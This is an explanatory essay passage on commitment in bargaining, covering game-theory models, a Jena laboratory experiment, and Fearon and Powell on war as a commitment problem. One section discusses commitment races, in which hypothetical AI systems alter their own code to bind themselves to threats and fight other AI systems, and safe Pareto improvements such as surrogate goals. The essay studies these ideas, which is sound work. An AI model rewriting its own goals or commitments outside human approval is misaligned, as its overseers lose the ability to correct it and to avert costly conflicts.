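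When both players try to commit, more reliable commitments make the outcome worse, because each player expects (1 − q²)/2 of the pie. On average they waste 1% of it if q is 0.1 and 81% if q is 0.9, yet trying remains the better choice for any q below 1. This changes when commitments are certain to hold, because a rival who tries cannot fail. A player who expects the other to commit might as well refrain and save the cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes in this case. In two of them one player takes everything, and in the third conflict is very likely. If committing costs 0.01 in the simplified game, each player in the third outcome commits 98% of the time. They destroy the pie in 96% of cases, and each expects to gain only 0.01.

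The published model differs from the simplified one mainly in including the small cost and letting players commit to any share they like, so their demand for everything is a result rather than an assumption. Pei (2025) restates the argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. If players split evenly when nobody commits, committing to half or less isn't worth the cost, because a flexible player does at least as well and avoids that cost. Players who commit will therefore demand more than half, and any two commitments will clash.

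A player who plans to claim 0.7 does better to claim everything 70% of the time and stay flexible otherwise. Only a flexible rival would accept the claim to 0.7, and that rival would also accept a claim to everything. Against a flexible rival, the mixed plan yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 instead of 0.7. It also does better against a committed rival, because the player incurs the cost of committing less often. Even a small cost therefore rules out moderate commitments, although these could have been compatible with each other.

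Each player in this model knows what the other wants. Miettinen (2022) reviews the field in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* and names as its key finding that costly commitments that might fail can make waste unavoidable even when both players know this. The model assumes that neither player can see the other's attempt before making their own, and that the pie cannot be recovered after a clash. But a strike that ends after a week destroys only a week's wages and profits.

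### When everyone has to agree

Many groups can act only if all their members consent. The European Union requires unanimity on taxation and foreign policy, and NATO requires it to admit a new member. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024; journal version 2025) extended the theory to such groups.

In their model, three or more members divide a pie over as many rounds as it takes. At the start of a round, each can declare a minimum share that it must receive in return for its vote. Each declaration binds its maker with the same probability, which we again call q, and otherwise fails. For example, a government might base its position in climate talks on its emissions per person, but new data might then undermine that position and give its negotiators an excuse to retreat. After the declarations, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and the others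 vote. If the proposal fails, they start again in the next round, when any share is worth a little less because of the delay.

Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which every member demands so much that the group can agree only if all the declarations, or all but one, fail. The table shows the outcome of this equilibrium when q is 0.5 and each round of delay reduces the pie's value by a tenth. The last column gives the lowest q at which the group also has an equilibrium without delay.

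| Members | Chance of a deal per round | Average rounds to a deal | Expected value of the pie | q needed to avoid delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 50% | 2 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| **5** | 19% | 5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| **10** | 1% | 93 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

No member of the group of ten softens its demand, even though a deal takes 93 rounds on average. The reason is easier to see with three members. Each can expect 0.30 from the whole process, so waiting for the next round is worth about 0.27. Each demands 0.455, which is what remains if the other two accept 0.27 each. If two declarations hold, those two members demand 0.91 in total, and the third would rather wait than accept the remaining 0.09.

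Neither of the two gains by asking for less to prevent this deadlock. The other would still insist on 0.455 and the third member needs 0.27, so the member who asked for less would get only 0.27, the same as by waiting. Asking for less would bring the deal forward, but the benefit would go to others, and that member would lose its chance of getting 0.455.

The group also cannot always rely on everyone making a fair demand. Suppose all three members ask for a third. If one declaration fails, the proposer can win that member's vote with less than a third and keep the difference. Another member could raise its own demand to capture this difference. It loses if both other declarations hold, but may gain if at least one fails. With three members, raising the demand is worth the risk when q is below 0.63. In a larger group, at least one declaration is more likely to fail, so raising a demand is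 more tempting, and fair demands survive only if commitments are very reliable.

An earlier version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), proved that even the shortest delay possible in equilibrium grows with the number of members. It also stressed that when fair demands are unstable, a member who expected all the others to hold back would still want to commit, so the waste isn't just a failure of coordination. The exact thresholds depend on the model's details. The 2023 version automatically released the proposer from its own declaration, which lowered the threshold for three members from 0.63 to 0.5.

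Requiring one vote fewer than unanimity removes the delay completely, whatever the size of the group and the value of q. In a group of ten that needs nine votes, the proposer can leave out one member, and will choose whoever would need the largest share to agree. A member who makes a high demand and is bound by it risks getting nothing, so each tries to ask for slightly less than the others. They undercut one another until nobody demands more than the value of waiting, and the first proposal passes. Under unanimity the proposer has to give every member enough to agree, so this competition can't start.

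Majority rule has drawbacks too. With three members, two votes needed and the same 10% discount, the proposer keeps 0.7, one of the others gets 0.3 and the last gets nothing. Each expects a third of the pie beforehand, because all are equally likely to be the proposer, but the actual split is very unequal. Unanimity also protects members from decisions that would leave them worse off than no decision. The model leaves this out, because the worst that can happen to an outvoted member is to receive no pie. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that governments that fear being outvoted might accept a rule of all but one, since it would only stop a single member from blocking everyone else.

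They also argue that their predictions fit the record. The World Trade Organization's Doha round stalled after its membership had grown, and so did EU decisions in sensitive areas after the enlargement of 2004. This is weak evidence, because new members bring more varied interests as well as more vetoes, and that could slow decisions even if nobody made commitments. Changing the voting rule also works only if the group can go ahead without the holdout. Nine countries can divide a budget without the tenth, but they can't carry out a project that needs all ten.

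### What people did in the laboratory

All these models assume that people will take whatever a commitment can get them. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this assumption with 288 students in Jena, Germany. The students played sixteen rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, one student proposed how to divide 12 euros and the other responded. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so agreeing gained the pair 10 euros.

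Each student played one of three versions. In the first, responders set the smallest offer they would accept but could not announce it. In the second, responders announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In the third, both players announced binding minimums at the same time, and then the proposer made an offer.

If players are purely selfish, theory predicts that responders who can commit will demand 10 euros and get them, since the proposer can do no better than the 2 euros left over. The proposer gains nothing by committing in the third version either, and does better to wait, see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. But if both players demand too much, they can lose the 10 euros, just as the parties who bargained by post lost their sale.

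The students were much more moderate. Responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, and none of them demanded 10. When both sides could commit, proposers committed too, and by the end nearly every commitment on either side was to 5 or 6 euros. In the last rounds, almost all pairs in the two commitment versions reached a deal. Compared with the first version, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit and 26 points more likely when both could. Responders earned about 3.6 euros by the end of the first version and about 6 in the others, while proposers earned about 6 in all three. The ability to commit helped responders mainly by preventing failed deals.

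Chlaß and Miettinen doubt that a dislike of unequal shares explains all of this, because proposers in the first version pressed their advantage much harder than responders did in the second. Random error could explain the responders' moderation but not why proposers bound themselves to half. The explanations that fit best are that people treat others well when those others have left them good options, and that people care about having equal power to choose.

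The results count against the assumption that people grab everything they can, but they don't test the q² result. Commitments in the experiment were free and always held, and under those conditions two matching commitments to half are an equilibrium even for selfish players. The students also had an obvious fair division to aim for and plenty of practice. When both could commit, the agreement rate rose by about 2 percentage points per round, so early rounds were much more wasteful than later ones. Governments and firms rarely get sixteen practice rounds, and they often disagree about what an equal share would be.

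Chlaß and Miettinen describe a related but less reassuring experiment, in which Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders choose both a minimum and a penalty for going below it. Responders often chose a penalty too small to bind them, although proposers conceded more to those who chose a large one. Responders also behaved much the same whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, which suggests the risk of a deadlock did little to restrain them.

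### What decides between conflict and agreement

The outcome depends largely on how much a player can keep by giving way to a rival who is already bound. In the simplified pie game with q at 0.5, suppose each player can try to claim 0.7 instead of everything. Against a rival who tries, refraining yields 0.4 on average (0.3 if the rival's claim holds and 0.5 if it fails), while trying yields 0.375. Against a rival who refrains, trying is still better, at 0.6 compared with 0.5. The game is now Chicken instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player who expects the other to try will refrain. In general, this happens when the claim is smaller than (1 + q)/2, which is 0.75 here. A larger claim leaves the other player too little to make yielding worthwhile.

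Dutta's 2024 model centers on a penalty for conceding that rises with the amount conceded and that the players know in advance. The one-round version in Dutta's 2012 thesis illustrates this. Suppose the penalty equals the part of the demand a player concedes, and one player demands 0.8 in the hope that the other will settle for 0.2. The other can demand 0.5 instead. Retreating from 0.5 to 0.2 would bring a penalty of 0.3 and leave it with −0.1, so it prefers a deadlock, which is worth 0. The first player can retreat from 0.8 to 0.5 and still have 0.2 after the same penalty, so it backs down.

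The first player has made the other's commitment credible by asking for too much. With these costs, a division can last only if each side gets between a third and two thirds. If backing down cost nine times the amount conceded, each side would have to get between 47% and 53%. Higher costs don't lead to more conflict here, because both players can work out beforehand who would yield. Players in Crawford's model can't predict this, because they don't yet know the costs when they make their demands.

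The 2024 model allows further rounds after a deadlock. Players agree at once if they never follow a plan that both would rather replace. In other equilibria, the players start with extreme demands and gradually soften them, so agreement is somewhat delayed.

It also helps if only one side has a reason to commit. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), the players take turns to propose, and their commitments expire after each round. The proposer gains nothing by committing, for the same reason as in the Jena experiment, so only the responder commits, and they agree immediately. If each round of delay shrinks the pie by a tenth, commitments cost almost nothing and there are many possible rounds, the first proposer gets 47% of the pie and the responder 53%. Commitment affects the division but doesn't cause deadlock. Miettinen and Perea note that waste would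 return if the commitments lasted into later rounds.

Finally, players can benefit from restraint when each division becomes the starting point for the next. Pei studies two players who divide a new pie in every period. Each can commit at a small cost or stay flexible. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's pie, and if both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached. A union and an employer who begin each year's talks from the previous contract are in a similar position.

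If outside events determined the starting point, the players would behave as they do in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model and would never commit to less than the whole pie. But when each division sets a precedent, a player who gives way loses future shares as well as the present one. Committing to half then has a purpose, because a rival who claims the whole pie gets nothing and the old precedent stands.

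Pei shows that if the players are patient and the cost of committing is low, there are equilibria in which both commit to claiming half the pie in almost every period. They can't do so in every period, because if both were certain to commit, either could save the cost by staying flexible, and the other would then have a reason to claim the whole pie. So each player occasionally stays flexible and occasionally claims the whole pie, but does both less often as the cost falls and the players grow more patient.

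These equilibria don't rely on threats to waste the pie, which players would be tempted to abandon when the time came. But Pei proves only that they exist, and the same game also has equilibria in which, once one player has the whole pie as its starting point, both claim everything almost every time. Whether two rivals settle into restraint or repeated conflict depends on what each expects of the other, and the model doesn't explain where those expectations come from.

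## Commitment races and conditional commitments

The bargaining models above fix when players commit. If players can choose the timing, they may hurry. In a commitment race, each player gains by committing before the others, and so commits too early. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set out the idea in a 2019 blog post, *The Commitment Races problem*. The post is about future AI systems, but most of its reasoning applies to anyone who can make binding commitments.

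### How a race starts

Kokotajlo calls agents cowards and bullies if they choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its situation came about, so in Chicken it swerves when it sees that the other driver has no steering wheel, even if the other driver threw the wheel away to make it swerve. It will also threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

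Reputation usually limits both tendencies. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect another demand tomorrow, and so has a reason to refuse. But this reason loses its force when a single encounter matters enough, or when nobody else will learn the outcome.

If your rival will yield to any commitment it learns about, you gain by committing first. Being first depends on what each player has learned about the other when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose Ann throws away her steering wheel on Monday, and Ben, who hasn't heard, throws away his on Tuesday. Ann's commitment didn't influence Ben, so they crash. Suppose instead that on Sunday Ann works out, from what she knows of Ben, that he will throw away his wheel on Tuesday whatever she does. She keeps hers and swerves, so she has lost the race to a commitment that Ben hadn't yet made when she decided. AI systems might be able to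 predict one another this way by reading or simulating each other's code.

This makes it risky to think for long, because an agent that studies its rivals before committing may learn of commitments that it will then have to yield to. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Both do better if the game goes on for a while, but each wants to stop just before the other does, and by backward induction the first player stops at once. Similarly, all the agents would benefit from learning more before they committed, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

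Finally, hasty commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

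For example, suppose the systems have 100 computers to share, and system A can use all 100 while system B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A has adopted Kalai–Smorodinsky and B has adopted Nash, A claims 67 and B claims 50, which is 17 more computers than they have. Each sees the other as a bully and has bound itself to punish bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two such systems meeting many years later and finding themselves locked into all-out war. If A had adopted Nash and B had adopted Kalai–Smorodinsky, they would have claimed 50 and 33, leaving 17 computers unclaimed.

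Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might carry out ruinous threats even if people rarely do, because AI systems can bind themselves far more easily, just by altering their code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. He also thinks that the fear of retaliation or a bad reputation may restrain a powerful AI system less than it restrains a person. Still, he says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he offers reasoning and examples but no data.

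### Whether agents would yield

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the premise that rational agents give way to whoever commits first. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one has committed to demanding $6. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player demanding $6 would then average slightly less than the $5 they could have had by asking for a fair share. The table extends this rule to larger demands, using exact fractions such as 5/6 rather than probabilities slightly below them.

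| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| **$6** | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| **$8** | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| **$9** | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

This is much milder than a vow to punish bullies, because two players who honestly disagree by a dollar about what is fair lose the deal one time in six instead of every time.

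Kokotajlo accepts that agents like this would escape the race, because they don't look only at the consequences of each choice. He worries that we may not build them. In standard game theory, players should make the best reply to whatever their opponent has done, and developers might build that rule into an AI system. A system might also pick up the rule early on, before it is wise enough to choose a better one.

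A further reply came in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published in April 2026. The agenda's author pointed out that a greedy commitment is foolish only if you know that your opponent will resist it, and someone who commits early doesn't know that yet.

Suppose a player expects one opponent in ten to yield to anything and the others to follow Yudkowsky's rule. Demanding $9 is then worth 0.1 × $9 + 0.9 × $5 = $5.40 on average, more than the $5 from a fair split. The opponents who resist could restore the deterrent by accepting about 50% of the time instead of 56%. But if more than five opponents in nine yield to anything, demanding $9 pays even if all the others always refuse. A race therefore requires only that enough agents yield. Kokotajlo notes that where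 most agents resist exploitation, aggressive commitments mainly lead to fights, and the incentive to make them disappears.

The computer scientist Wei Dai is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thinks others got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. I think the example of the 100 computers shows part of the difficulty, because a rule for resisting unfair demands needs a definition of fairness, and the two standard definitions disagree in that case. Dai suggests that everyone may end up trying to win these races as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to solve.

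### Whether there is any hurry

An April 2025 blog post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that the time pressure is an illusion. A player must commit before looking at its rival's commitment, but it can put off looking for as long as it likes and use the time to think.

Each side then chooses without knowing the other's choice, so the post proposes graded penalties to limit the losses from small clashes. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each round of destruction causes a smaller one, until both sides are left with 47%. They lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Larger clashes destroy much more. By my calculation, two claims of 60% would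 leave each side with only 20%, and two claims of two thirds would leave nothing. The scheme therefore works only if both sides guess well, and according to the post, superintelligent systems can be expected to do so.

The post's author soon lost confidence in the argument. One difficulty is that it's hard to decide what to commit to without imagining the rival, and a player who imagines the rival accurately enough has in effect looked at it. A few days later the author found a "potentially fatal flaw". A player who has vowed to reject all ultimatums could do better by making an exception for rivals who bound themselves without foreseeing the exception. Giving in to these rivals gains something, and the exception can't have encouraged them, since they didn't know about it. But if players make this exception, those who commit rashly and in ignorance benefit, and the race may start again. The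 author still thought that graded penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Players would be less likely to clash if their commitments could depend on each other. In 2009 the economist Ludovic Renou studied unconditional commitments. In his commitment games, as described in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each player first rules out some of its own actions, and then they play with the actions that remain. Like Schelling's fixed commitments, these can help in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma, but is usually harder to construct.

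Conditional commitments can be circular. Suppose both suspects promise to do whatever the other does. They could both stay quiet or both inform, and the promises don't determine which. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. In an example from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010), two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

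Their solution is to let a commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer or no lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and are aggressive otherwise. The lawyers know each other's types. The table uses the same payoffs as the example of the two suspects.

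| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperate | No lawyer, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperate** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 2. A spouse who switches to anything else gets at most 1, because the other side's lawyer notices and turns aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer commits a spouse to cooperate if the other spouse is committed to cooperating in response. These conditional commitments make cooperation stable even though the couple play the game only once.

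Computer programs can do the same job. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Both suspects could submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, stay quiet; otherwise, inform." If they do, the programs match and both stay quiet, so each suspect gets 2. A suspect who submits anything else meets a program that informs, and gets at most 1. Neither suspect can gain by switching programs alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

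This equilibrium is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both inform. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more tolerant program. With a small probability, say 5%, it stays quiet outright. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and copies that. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation stays quiet outright, on average after 20 levels. Every level above then copies it, so both programs stay quiet, even if their text differs. The drawback is that the program stays quiet one time in twenty even against an opponent that always informs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs of this general kind can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, unless they share a source of random numbers.

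### Why bad outcomes remain

It is also an equilibrium for both spouses to hire tough lawyers, because if only one switched, both would still get 1. This trap is easy to escape, since a spouse who switches to a flexible lawyer loses nothing and gains if the other does the same. A bigger difficulty is that there are too many good equilibria.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game with finitely many actions, conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. For the two suspects, that minimum is 1. In the proof, each player submits a joint plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the players carry them out. Otherwise, they use their fallbacks. When the plan calls for a random choice of actions, the players add their numbers and use the part after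 the decimal point to make the choice. If either player picks its number at random, the result is random, so the other can't rig it.

Suppose the first suspect's plan is that both stay quiet with a probability of 60%, and that otherwise the first informs while the second stays quiet. The first would then get 2.4 on average and the second 1.2. If the second suspect expects this plan, their best reply is to submit it too, because the fallbacks would give them only 1. The reverse plan, in which the second suspect gets 2.4, is just as stable. But if each submits the plan that favours them, the plans don't match, so both inform and get 1. Conditional commitments therefore solve the Prisoner's Dilemma but create a bargaining problem, because the suspects have to settle on the same plan and each prefers a different one.

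People often solve such problems by talking. Kalai and colleagues picture an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. If they can talk first, they will probably settle on the same contract. But talking won't help if one of them arrives bound to sign only their favourite, and each has a reason to arrive that way.

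The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could add a clause that cancels its demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible. But a rival that expected this clause could safely demand more, so each system may prefer to leave it out.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested another approach in 2022. Players who can't agree on who should win may still be able to agree to make losing and fighting less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way they bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it.

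Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

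An ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who dares, can fail here. Each player would get 3 on average, so a player who expects to win and get 5 would refuse, and a player who doesn't expect to win might pretend otherwise. The players can accept the agreement in the table without settling who would have won, because it leaves each of them at least as well off in every row.

The extra payoffs come from the second player's option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never normally use it, because swerving is always better for them. Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have bound themselves in advance to act on the result. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, which leaves them with 5 and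 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

The agreement keeps some chance of a crash so that the players' incentives don't change. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so in the equilibrium where they choose at random, for example, each dares one time in six both with and without the agreement. If they instead got 4 each when both wrote "dare", daring would always beat swerving. Both would then dare and get 4, and a player who would otherwise have won 5 would be worse off. The guarantee depends on people playing two games with the same structure in the same way.

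The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two ways AI systems could apply the idea. In a simulated conflict, the systems make the same demands as before, but if they fail to agree, they abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. With a surrogate goal, a system gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. An adversary would then threaten the new goal, and carrying out the threat would leave the original goal unharmed.

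A system may still have reason to reject a safe Pareto improvement. Its rivals might bargain harder once conflict is less damaging, whether or not they take part themselves. The systems might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) studied programs that act as they otherwise would, but propose something better for both sides if the result would be wasteful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they found conditions under which every agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. These conditions include assumptions about how agents expect others to treat them, and the results assume that agents commit independently.

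The Center thinks that advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements on their own, but it worries that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will make crude commitments that rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid a system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the system could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

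### What the players must be able to see

All these remedies require some transparency between the players, but not the same amount.

| Remedy | What each player must be able to check |
|---|---|
| **Kalai and colleagues' devices** | Which device the other has chosen, and how it responds to each alternative |
| **Tennenholtz's programs** | The full text of the other program, and that this program is the one that will run |
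| **Zhu and colleagues' joint plans** | What action the other proposes, and whether it has agreed to the plan |
| **DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs** | What the other program would have done against different opponents |

Zhu and colleagues propose the least demanding scheme. Players announce what they intend to do, and each then decides whether to commit to the combined plan, which binds them only if everyone commits. Nobody has to reveal a strategy or any code, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the scheme needs something outside the players to enforce the plan.

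Checking code is harder than the theory suggests. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that these methods have problems when players can't inspect a program fully, or when its owner can change it after inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the players can verify only afterwards. Human institutions can also be partly transparent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) notes that one company can read another's bylaws. But bylaws don't specify everything a company will do, and its owners can usually amend them.

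Transparency can also make things worse, because a system that can prove it will cooperate can also prove that it will never back down. Timing matters a great deal, because players who see each other's commitments before anyone is bound can make their own depend on the others'. If they see them only afterwards, they may find that they are already in conflict. A company that wanted to promise "we will slow down if our rivals do" would need its rivals to see and believe the promise before they had committed themselves to going faster.

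## When the parties cannot bind themselves

In the last two sections, oaths and vows did harm because players could bind themselves too easily, but groups also suffer when their members can't bind themselves enough. In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. Political scientists have used the idea mostly to explain war.

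### Why states fight instead of settling

War damages both sides, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand to something like its expected result. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and war does 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. Both would prefer any split that gives the stronger state more than 50 and less than 70.

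In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that most of the usual explanations don't account for what stops states from finding such a split. The lack of a world government to restrain states isn't enough to explain it. Nor is a state's expectation that it will gain more from a war than it loses, because that state would still prefer to get the same gains without fighting. Fearon found two explanations that work even for rational leaders who serve their state as a whole.

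One reason rivals fight instead of compromising is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to hide or exaggerate them. In February 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and so refused to compromise. Japan's estimate rested on much better intelligence, but the Russians would have dismissed a bare claim of strength, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without spoiling it.

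The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides can know everything about each other and still fight.

### A deal that beats war and still fails

Suppose two sides divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles the division for both periods, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second.

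| | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| **War now** | 130 | 50 |
| **A deal both prefer to war** | 140 | 60 |
| **The most the declining side can get by waiting** | 120 | 80 |

Fighting now gives the declining side 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. Only 100 is available in the first period, so a deal that gives it 140 must include at least 40 in the second. By then the rising side can get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it won't accept the 60 that the deal would leave it. Even if the rising side gives up everything in the first period, the declining side can expect at most 100 now and 20 later, so it attacks. Each side ends up 10 worse off than under the deal, so the rising side would bind itself to the deal if it could.

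Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition for this. If both sides value the future as much as the present, war follows when

M_R(next) − M_R(now) > B − [M_R(now) + M_D(now)]

Here B is the total to be divided, and M_R and M_D are what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting. The left-hand side is the shift in power, and the right-hand side is what fighting now would destroy. In the example, the shift is 80 − 50 = 30 and the loss is 200 − 180 = 20. If war destroyed more than 15 for each side, the loss would exceed the shift and the declining side would do better to wait. A slower decline would also help. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.3, the rising side could get just 60 by fighting later, so it could keep the deal.

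Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. The argument holds even if neither side is greedy or suspicious. Both would like to avoid the losses of war and both know it, but the rising side will still have a reason to ask for more.

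One way to avoid war is for the rising side to limit its own growth. Suppose it gives up enough of its new strength to leave the declining side a 45% chance of winning next period. The declining side can then secure 45 − 10 = 35 by fighting later, so if it receives the whole first-period flow, waiting is worth at least 135. The rising side can get up to 65, compared with 50 from war. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This works only if states can reliably hand over or destroy the source of power. If the rising side could quietly rebuild, its promise not to do so would raise the original problem again.

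### First strikes, strategic ground and the price of deterrence

A commitment problem can also arise when neither side is in decline. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings don't help, because a victim can't retaliate. In the dispute over territory worth 100, suppose that whichever state attacks first wins 70% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 60, after subtracting 10 for the losses of war. A peaceful split would have to give each state at least 60, or 120 in total, which is more than the territory is worth. If surprise raised the chance of winning only to 55%, attacking first would be worth 45 and an even split would hold. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more often aggravate other causes by shrinking the range of workable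 deals.

States also bargain over things that are sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. But fear of further demands isn't always enough to cause a war. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which the weaker state gives way step by step without a war, as long as each concession changes the odds of winning one only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds abruptly.

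Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power drive all three cases. Even a state that declines to strike first shifts power to its rival, which can then use the advantage of surprise.

Powell also describes a commitment problem that arises without any shift in power. States that can't promise not to attack must pay to deter each other indefinitely. If two very patient states together spend a quarter of their resources on arms every year, and a war would destroy only a fifth of those resources, at least one state prefers to fight. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require starting the war at the best available moment.

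### How well the account holds up

Long wars are some of the best evidence that an inability to commit can cause war. If the two sides fought only because they were unsure of each other's strength, they should stop once they learned it. But 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's abilities well. Powell makes a similar argument about 1939. He argues that Britain became readier to fight as it grew surer that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy Hitler, not because it had misjudged how much he would accept. Powell acknowledges that this is a judgment about what would have happened if each side had understood the other, and Hitler did hope until late August that Britain would back down.

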